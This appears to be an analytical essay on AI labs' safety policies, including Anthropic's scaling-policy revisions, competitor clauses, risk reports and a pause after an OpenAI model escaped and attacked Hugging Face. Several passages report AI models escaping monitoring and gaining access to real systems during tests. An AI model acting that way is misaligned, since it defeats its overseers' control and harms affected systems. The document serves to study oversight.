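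But the pause came a month after the incident, and OpenAI named both the incident and the test results as causes. Without the incident, it might have read the same results more generously. Its earlier controls had also depended on how capable it expected a model to be. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. A company that reserves its strictest checks for models it expects to be dangerous gets too little protection whenever its forecast is too low. Strict checks for every large model would take more resources, but they wouldn't depend on the forecast.

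California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether OpenAI's own review gates were strict enough before July.

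The timing makes the 2026 decisions hard to interpret. Suppose one company's gates stop 80% of unsafe launches in any year, while another's stop 80% in the months after a serious accident but only 20% once attention has faded. Both would have had an 80% chance of stopping an unsafe launch in September 2026, so a launch stopped then doesn't show which kind of company OpenAI is. If OpenAI stopped a similar launch after two years without a serious accident, that would be evidence of consistently strict gates, because the first company would be four times as likely as the second to stop it.

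OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The timing was awkward, since OpenAI announced the decision one day before its annual developers' conference. But GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had followed the week before, and the company promised more models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. By November 9, OpenAI's *Safety* page included GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. The company also hopes to train further models from the same base, so most of its investment may not be lost.

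According to thezvi, Altman treated the decision as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, the gate worked, but a company that wants satisfied customers already has reason to hold back a model that misleads them about its work. GPT-4o's flattery was harder to stop because users seemed to like it, and a capability that is dangerous mainly to people outside the company could be just as popular with customers.

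## Can a company commit itself in advance to slow down?

Anyone who blocks a launch in its last week immediately sets back colleagues who have already done the work. A company can try to avoid that confrontation by writing a rule for delays years earlier, before anyone knows which product it will affect. Anthropic tried this in 2023, when it promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and in November it announced that it was delaying a training run anyway.

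### Why decide early?

Suppose a company in 2023 is considering a rule that would make it pause for three months in 2026. It estimates its loss from the pause at 10 and the harm avoided at 15, so it adopts the rule. By 2026, the loss falls in the current quarter, while the harm is still years away. If the executives now count distant harm at only half its value, they value avoiding it at 7.5, which is less than the loss of 10, so they cancel the pause, although the danger hasn't changed. They will keep the rule only if breaking it would do the company more than 2.5 in damage through lost staff, embarrassment or legal trouble.

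But the company may also have learned by 2026 that rivals would carry on regardless, in which case the pause might prevent only 6 of the 15. Even executives who gave distant harm its full weight would then cancel the pause. Outsiders can't easily tell impatient executives from well-informed ones, since both will say that circumstances have changed, and a rule strict enough to bind the impatient ones also binds the well-informed ones. Advance commitment therefore makes sense only when weak resolve is a bigger danger than a badly written rule, and people disagree about which of the two was Anthropic's problem.

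### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more dangerous models.

| Version | In force from | Changes that affect slowing down |
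|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards; a promise to define ASL-4 by the time models reach ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the commitment; relaxes the three-month testing schedule to six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define each level's tests one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
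| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the unilateral commitment; promises delays only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic would consider pausing in other situations; revises the automated-research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | None; expands outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Excludes cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing |

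Anthropic seems to have made some of these changes because it learned from experience. Its rule requiring tests every three months was meant to protect careful work, but the routine testing left teams too little time to improve the tests, so the company relaxed the schedule.

The changes of spring 2025 are harder to classify. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had once promised to define ASL-4 by then. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later said it had defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4, though it hadn't published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised.

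Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month. It argued that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through an insider stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic adopted it just as the standard was about to apply for the first time.

Version 3.0 made a much larger change by separating what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the strictest safeguards into the industry recommendations and said it could not commit to following those on its own.

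### Karnofsky's case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He was defending his own work and his employer's decision, but he also knew better than almost anyone how the old policy worked.

Karnofsky never expected these policies to produce a voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards. METR's original proposal allowed a company to continue without adequate safeguards if other developers posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy also warned that it might revise its commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily think Anthropic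 had firmly promised to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Karnofsky thinks the policy worked well at ASL-3. Anthropic needed filters that would stop people from tricking its models into helping with weapons. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products, other staff had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and partners who sold the models had to run the same filters. Because the goal was public and had the leadership's support, busy people in several departments helped. Karnofsky believes the filters are stronger than they would have been without the policy, though he isn't sure they were worth the effort.

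At the next level, Karnofsky objected to a promise to pause unilaterally, partly because it might hand the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic made the same argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky doubts that all the companies would slow down if they could trust each other, because he thinks some of those close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity.

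Karnofsky also thought the required safeguards could not be ready in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and staff generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. RAND, a research organisation, had described the strongest level of such security as currently impossible and likely to need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky concluded that Anthropic would have to stop development, perhaps for years, or restrict its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

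A pause might not convince anyone else of the danger either. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a long period of this kind of uncertainty, during which a company that paused might seem to be raising a false alarm.

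If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it might have to stop training new models. Karnofsky argues that this gave staff a strong reason to conclude that the model fell short of the threshold, or that the safeguards were nearly ready. He reports enormous pressure to reach such conclusions and says he felt it himself, but he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

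This pressure can change a decision without anyone lying. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. Missing a real crossing costs 9, and a false alarm costs *C*. Assessors who want to minimise the expected cost declare a crossing when

9*p* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If a false alarm causes only a little extra work (*C* = 1), they declare a crossing once *p* exceeds 10%, but if it causes a long pause (*C* = 9), they wait until *p* exceeds 50%. If the same evidence gives a model a 30% chance of being over the threshold, they would declare a crossing in the first case and clear the model in the second.

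### The case against revising it

The critics' strongest argument builds on Zvi Mowshowitz's point about Anthropic's freedom to change its policy. A company needs an advance commitment only for times when it will want to do something else. If it revises the commitment as such a time approaches, people have no reason to rely on its next one.

Three groups might have relied on Anthropic's promise. A rival that expected Anthropic to pause could pause too without falling behind it. An employee might have accepted a job, or stayed in one, because the company had promised to stop if necessary. A regulator might have postponed a strict law because the leading companies seemed to be restraining themselves. All three would now have good reason to trust a similar promise less, even from a company that meant to keep it.

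The critics can be right even if every revision was reasonable, because a company can have a respectable reason for each change and still end up with a policy that never delays anything. Anthropic dropped the promise about ASL-4 tests two months before its first ASL-3 model, narrowed the security standard in the month that model came out, and gave up its commitment to pause when it thought the next thresholds might be two years away.

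Two of Karnofsky's arguments can also support a promise to pause. The first is that a company may be unable to build the safeguards in time, but that is exactly when it would want such a promise. A rule that applies only when the safeguards are achievable will mostly apply when no long pause is needed. The second is that the prospect of a pause distorts risk assessments. If so, the company could keep the pause and give the assessment to people who lose nothing by reporting that a risk threshold has been crossed.

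Mowshowitz also questions how much Anthropic's lead is worth. Anthropic hopes rivals will copy its safety practices, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws rivals into a race for superintelligence, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. Amodei partly concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example from behind, though less powerfully. So if Anthropic lost its lead, it would have less influence over safety, but the race might slow slightly.

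### How well do these arguments hold up?

The argument about losing the lead depends heavily on how long a pause lasts. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, Amodei said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks and would fall far behind by pausing for two years. Karnofsky's argument is strong against the old promise, which set no limit on the pause, but much weaker against a promise to pause for up to six weeks.

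His account of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for his employer, although it also supports the change he wanted. Outsiders can't check his view that none of the resulting decisions was unreasonable. Even if he is right, those assessments mostly concerned models still some distance from the next thresholds, and the pressure would have been worse for a borderline model.

Removing the automatic pause should make it easier to report a high risk honestly. But the company can then publish the report and continue as planned, which makes the assessment more accurate but less influential. Karnofsky replies that the old policy worked mostly because it set a public goal, and people knew that missing it would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He expects the new policy's published goals to work the same way. His best evidence is the ASL-3 filters,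 but Anthropic built them while the promise to pause was still in force, so they don't show how hard staff would have worked without it.

The critics overstate how easily Anthropic can revise its policy. Karnofsky started pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and the revision took a year of considerable effort. Still, a year is too short to reassure anyone who needs the rule to hold two years from now.

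GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't follow, but it worries that other developers will use the change to Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's record since then doesn't show whether that worry was justified. OpenAI adopted stricter controls in August 2026, but by then its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which gave it a much stronger reason to act than anything in Anthropic's policy.

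Karnofsky makes a good case that Anthropic should have replaced the old promise, but a weaker one for leaving so few situations in which the company has to slow down.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its unilateral promise with three *competitor clauses*, provisions that make a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In these clauses, "highly capable" describes a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The clauses are the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as in version 3.0.

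| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
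| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these clauses requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind it. The promise about a clear lead doesn't apply because the competitor is close, and the promise about matching rivals doesn't apply because the competitor is careless. This may well be the usual situation when the most capable model changes about every seven weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the clauses don't cover, which commits it to very little.

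Each promise also applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, which it may not get because companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. Anthropic says it will use its best judgement when it isn't sure. Karnofsky regards the promises mainly as statements of intent and expects them to do little good or harm as written. He would rather give Anthropic flexibility than commit it to an expensive delay that might help nobody.

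The definition of "highly capable" matters for the same reason. Under version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 requires the overall pace to become dramatically faster, unless the models could replace the company's researchers. If a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and AI models doubled it back to normal, that doubling alone would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at its old speed. The new definition may be better, but it also postpones the point at which the two promises to delay could apply.

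A clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite this framework, so these conditions may change.

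The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. The company presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one developer adopts them. It warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers do. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the weakest rival's.

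### Following the weaker or the stronger rival

The direction of a competitor clause can matter more than how careful each company was at the start. For example, two companies' protection against theft and misuse might be scored out of 100. Company A has better security, and Company B has better filters.

| | Company A | Company B | Each follows the weaker | Each follows the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
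| Security against theft | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Filters against misuse | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 |

Suppose company A has stricter security and company B has stricter filters. If each relaxes the safeguard that is stricter than its rival's, both end up with B's weaker security and A's weaker filters. If each instead adopts its rival's stricter safeguard, both improve. Anthropic's clause about adopting better safeguards follows the second approach, but it commits the company only to trying.

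Secrecy makes following the weaker rival more dangerous. Suppose both companies now have a security score of 60, but each underestimates the other by 5 points. A thinks B is at 55 and drops to 55. B then thinks A is at 50 and drops to 50, and so on, even though neither wanted to be the less secure company. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival could stop this. If both companies kept at least 5 points above their estimate of the other, A would estimate B at 55 and stay at 60. A margin of 2 points would only slow the decline, because it is smaller than the error.

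The same mistake does less harm when companies follow the stronger rival. A company that misreads the rival's score of 80 as 75 improves only to 75, which is still better than where it started.

A commitment to slow down only if all competitors are careful lets the least careful one decide whether anyone has to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* had criticised an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". But in November 2026, Anthropic said it was slowing down without waiting for its rivals.

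### Six weeks without a binding rule

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that developers needed to improve their models more slowly. On November 30, Amodei announced in a sequel that Anthropic had postponed the start of *pre-training*, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

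Anthropic would start pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November. According to Mathur, Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training, and needed time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

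The reassignments are better evidence of a real sacrifice than the announcement alone, because the reassigned staff can't spend those weeks making models more capable. Anthropic had also delayed the launch of some models and the full internal deployment of an advanced one, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei acknowledged it would make up for part of the delay.

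Nobody outside Anthropic can see when training starts or, as Tech Trenches points out, confirm the original date. The best independent support for the delay is the legal risk a company takes if it makes a false statement in a prospectus. In its prospectus of October 26, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay and, because of the legal risk, believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The disclosure also complicates Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

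The delay may have done Anthropic little harm. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of the delay's effect. The delay was also shorter than an earlier one. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

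Some critics think six weeks is far too short to matter much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

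Nothing in Anthropic's competitor clauses clearly required this delay, which makes it harder to argue that a company will slow down only if a rule forces it to. But Anthropic set the new standard itself, and it alone will decide in January whether the standard has been met. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the safety work wasn't good enough, but he published no test that outsiders could use to hold him to that. An advance rule could have named the security tests the company had to pass and limited the delay to, say, three months. That would have mostly resolved Karnofsky's objection to an open-ended pause, and critics would know if Anthropic broke its word.

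Anthropic has adopted one rule of this sort, which Amodei calls an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, although it may use the model for safety, security and alignment work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Executives have little reason to break a rule that delays them by only two weeks, but most missing safeguards would take longer than that to build.

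## Which planning routines keep long-term risks on the agenda?

A company rarely has to decide whether to postpone a training run, but most weeks it has a launch to prepare. Work on safeguards for later models progresses only if somebody has a reason to do it. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it introduced a public list of safety goals with dates and a risk report due every few months. Both routines are meant to give people a reason to do that work, and GovAI describes them as compensation for the weaker commitment.

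### Goals with dates

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, each with a target date. Anthropic logs every goal it meets, changes or drops. Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete text, while the public version has some redactions.

Anthropic wants the Roadmap to act as a *forcing function*, meaning a public goal, date or duty that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. Suppose a safety team needs the product team to change how it stores records, but the product team is busy with a launch. The safety team can only ask, unless the change is part of a public goal. In that case, if the product team refuses, the company may have to announce in January that it missed its target, which gives executives a reason to step in.

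Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly but doesn't treat its goals as hard commitments. Nothing happens automatically when a goal's date passes, and thezvi doubts that a policy built this way binds the company to much. Under the policy, Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it couldn't do the work, but it may change a goal after learning that other work would reduce risk more.

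Anthropic's *Previous goals* page and the Roadmap's log give the results up to October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data for safety purposes | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Counted as met on July 8 |
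| Prototype work under extreme security, first phase | May 15, 2026, later moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", without much work on physical security |
| Prototype a way to verify which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, partly unmet |
| Beat outside hackers at getting round the weapons filters | January 1, 2027 | Met October 6, 2026 |

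This is a good record for eight months, although Anthropic chose the goals and graded itself. The hacking result is the easiest to assess because Anthropic described how it compared an automated system with people who had earned or sought rewards for defeating its filters. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters. It took one or two days, while the reward programme had taken weeks or months. The comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal had also mentioned chemical ones.

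The extreme-security project missed its May date because Anthropic moved people to a broad list of ordinary security improvements. March and Simon might have predicted that the more distant work would be put off, but Anthropic expected the ordinary improvements to do more for safety, which its rule accepts as a reason for delay. The company finished the project's first phase by the new date.

Retiring the alignment goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to check samples of its training data against the Constitution, but stopped the routine checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had also planned to search thoroughly for flaws in its own arguments that its models were aligned, but did less of this than it intended and didn't explain why. Outsiders can't tell whether staff dropped the goal because they ran out of time, which goes against the rule, or because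 they learned that it was badly chosen, which the rule allows.

Five goals with target dates remained on October 19. Two were for policy papers, and none was specifically for alignment. Anthropic still promises to keep the public Constitution up to date and says it is considering which alignment goals would work best.

### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky, who helped design both the old policy and the new one, argues that a forcing function works best when its goal is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to a five-kilometre run, where someone trying to beat a personal record will probably finish faster than someone trying to beat the world record.

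His best example is the ASL-3 filters against weapons misuse, which met a demanding goal. He writes that researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy required strong protection, and that the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

The matching security goal worked less well because staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal a model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard, which the company could probably have met without some of the new controls. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data could leave the network, and Karnofsky worries that the company neglected duller improvements elsewhere. The requirements for the next level were so far off that staff could either bet on projects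 unlikely to succeed or keep improving security gradually.

These examples fit his claim, but he judged them afterwards. If the filters had failed, he could have called that goal unachievable too and kept his claim. A fairer test would record people's confidence in advance, as the Roadmap does for some goals. Anthropic was highly confident about the two goals due on April 1, and moderately confident about the hacking goal and parts of the alignment goal. It met the first two roughly on time, met the hacking goal early and retired the alignment goal. These results are consistent with honest predictions, but four goals are too few to show much.

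Achievable goals can also fall short of what safety requires. For example, if the protection needed for a future model would take three years to build, an achievable one-year goal might cover only a third of it. If the model arrived at the end of that year, the company would have met its goal but would still lack two-thirds of the protection. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry do aim at full protection, but they have no dates.

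### Reports that don't wait for a launch

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has a model to release. Each report sets out how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out the format in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* "as practice" for later obligations. The first official report followed in February 2026 and the second on August 14.

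This schedule protects the analysis in two ways. The people writing the report aren't holding up a particular product, so colleagues have less reason to hurry them. They also have to cover internal models that exceed earlier ones in certain risks, even if those models never launch. A review held only before public launches would miss such models. The August report, for example, discussed Model 2, a system that Anthropic was using internally and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

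Each report must also review changes in safeguards, internal deployments since the last report and missed Roadmap goals. Karnofsky saw an earlier safeguards report influence daily decisions. Staff could still change how a filter worked, but when somebody proposed doing so, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

The August report corrected a serious omission in the February one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors tested and rated models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging.

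Anthropic later used an AI model to search the conversations. Staff read the 62 high-risk ones that hadn't come from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The February report had come out while the gap was open and did not consider these platforms. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

A company with another report due has an obvious place to admit a mistake like this, which it could leave uncorrected if it published only a single assessment. But somebody still has to find the mistake. The February report was prepared according to the procedure and still missed a gap that had been open for about nine months.

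thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of periodic reports at first and now values them, because Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it didn't have to. thezvi also points out a limitation that matters more for long-term analysis. The assessment of misalignment covers only the models Anthropic already has, and thezvi would like it to project the risk from later ones. A report can come out on time twice a year and still leave the next two years largely unexamined.

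### Between one report and the next

A Risk Report may have a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, the latest complete assessment can be about seven months old when the next one appears.

The gap has already affected one outside review. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

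The August report's cut-off was July 15. On July 23, Anthropic began searching its test transcripts and found that its models had gained access to real computer systems during evaluations. It disclosed three such incidents on July 30, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, as a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar stressed. The search began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so that disclosure seems to have prompted it rather than the reporting schedule.

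The August report covered the subject despite the cut-off. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. But its policy doesn't guarantee complete coverage of anything after the cut-off.

Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish from the day it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no deadline for that determination. If employees start using the model on June 1 and the company takes six weeks to decide, the analysis may not appear until mid-August.

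### When testing crowds out better tests

More frequent checks would shorten these gaps, but Anthropic had already relaxed its three-month testing schedule because frequent rounds left less time for developing better tests. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round three days late and that the extra time had produced better results. Some of the tests had also left out basic techniques for showing a model's full ability, such as step-by-step reasoning.

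Routine work can crowd out planning, even when the routine is meant to improve safety. Changing to a six-month interval leaves more time for planning. If a round takes nine weeks, a team on a 13-week cycle has four weeks left after each round, or 16 weeks a year. On a 26-week cycle, it has 17 weeks left after each round, or 34 weeks a year. In this case, halving the number of rounds more than doubles the time for inventing new tests.

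Developers need new tests because models eventually reach the top scores on old ones. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements. Running those tests twice as often would only have produced more top scores. A company could instead automate its established tests, run them continuously and reserve several months a year for developing replacements.

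### Forecasts that start work

A *forecast trigger*, unlike a reporting date, depends on how close a danger is expected to be. The company agrees that work on a safeguard must begin once the time until the expected danger is no longer than the time needed to build the safeguard.

Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build, and analysts expect a model to cross the relevant threshold in eighteen. Work must start within six months. Before anyone has started, new test results bring the forecast forward to nine months. The safeguard will now be at least three months late, unless the company can build it faster, and the remaining choices are all unattractive:

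- delay the model by three months;
- use the model with a weaker safeguard, such as restricting it to a few vetted people;
- add engineers, which takes them from other projects and may not save three months;
- use the model without the safeguard and accept the risk.

If a team had started three months before the forecast changed, it would have nine months of work left and could still finish on time.

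The eighteen-month forecast is also a poor basis for the trigger if it is a median, because a company that starts twelve months of work at month six has only an even chance of finishing before the model crosses the threshold. If analysts estimate a 10% chance that the model will cross the threshold within twelve months, a company that wants to be 90% sure of finishing in time has to start today.

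Triggers also put forecasters under the kind of pressure Karnofsky felt over the old thresholds. An executive who would lose ten engineers if the forecast dropped below twelve months has a reason to keep it above that. Someone who doesn't need those engineers should therefore be responsible for the forecast, and the company should record every revision and the reason for it.

Similarly, the tests in Anthropic's first policy were supposed to leave a safety margin, so that the effective scale of training could grow sixfold before a model reached the threshold. In Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, scale grows ninefold in a year, so a sixfold margin would last about ten months (log 6 / log 9 ≈ 0.82 years), which is too short for a safeguard that takes a year to prepare. Anthropic also found that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence, and in 2024 it replaced the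 fixed number with informal estimates.

Planning ahead worked for Anthropic's weapons filters. The company published its design for them in October 2024, when its teams were already building them, and put them into service in May 2025. Seven months' notice was enough to get the filters ready for the main products, but not for the contractor platforms.

### How the published forecasts have held up

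Anthropic's Roadmap discusses two thresholds that its models might cross. Early in 2026, the company said that in the "next few months" models might become able to significantly help expert-backed teams produce weapons far deadlier than anything in the past. The Next Web reported that by August, Anthropic thought its models might provide that level of help.

Anthropic had reworded the threshold in its policy in May, so the forecast might be less accurate than it looks. A model now has to be able to substitute for scarce human experts, and Anthropic concluded that its models couldn't. In the Roadmap, Anthropic still uses the older wording and promises to protect more uses of AI once it determines that its models have reached the threshold. Whether it has to provide that protection yet depends on which wording applies.

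Anthropic says the new definition matches the danger better, while thezvi worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help. Either could be right, but changing the definition makes the forecast much harder to score. A company that revises a threshold could avoid this by still reporting results against the old one for a year.

In its other forecast, Anthropic considers it plausible "as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. In August, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The forecast is almost impossible to refute, because this could be plausible in early 2027 and still not happen. Dated probabilities, such as a 20% chance by March and 50% by December, would give outsiders something to check.

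Even a vague forecast date helps with planning, because a developer can compare it with the dates when its safeguards are due. Anthropic expects that by the time its systems can automate research, it will have met most of its Roadmap goals and will be carrying out systematic alignment audits, although it has retired the goal that covered those audits. Its broad programme of security improvements isn't due until July 2027, several months after the earliest date in the forecast. A rule that strictly tied action to the forecast would already require Anthropic to speed up that programme or decide what to do without it.

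A forecast can also fail inside a company without anyone publishing it, as when OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped in July 2026.

### Rehearsing a different future

*Scenario planning* means testing decisions against several described futures instead of one forecast. Anthropic's extreme-security prototype is a partial example. Staff ran workloads in the kind of isolated environments the company might need if the world's best-resourced attackers targeted it, to find out how much productivity they would lose.

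In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, after the exercise, it planned to put some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments in the near future. The exercise may well have changed the decision, although Anthropic didn't publish the loss of productivity it measured. The exercise also tested only one possible future, and staff gave little attention to the physical security that would go with it.

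Executives could spend an afternoon practicing how they would respond to a shortened forecast. Analysts would tell them that a threshold expected in eighteen months is now nine months away, and ask them to choose whether to delay the model, restrict it, reassign engineers or accept the risk. They might discover that the sales team has already promised the model to every customer, or that nobody knows which engineers could build the necessary safeguard. They could then start fixing either problem before the threshold is reached.

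## Does corporate foresight or strategic planning work?

For decades, companies in other industries have written long-term plans and practised responding to different possible futures, so researchers can compare companies that do this with those that don't. *Strategic planning* is a regular process in which an organisation analyses its situation, sets goals and works out how to reach them. *Corporate foresight* is organised work to detect, interpret and respond to long-term change. A company can be good at one and bad at the other, for example by planning in detail for a future that doesn't happen.

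### Planning and performance

Researchers have studied planning much more than foresight. George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies, averaging 278 organisations per study. The average correlation between planning and performance was 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they first averaged the results within each study, so that studies with more correlations didn't count for more, they got 0.26.

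This relationship is modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, an organisation in the top half for planning has about a 57% chance of being in the top half for performance.

Formal planning, in which an organisation systematically analyses its situation and sets goals and plans, had the strongest link with performance. The link was almost as strong for comprehensive planning, which weighs many options before choosing one, and significantly weaker for participatory planning, which involves many interested groups.

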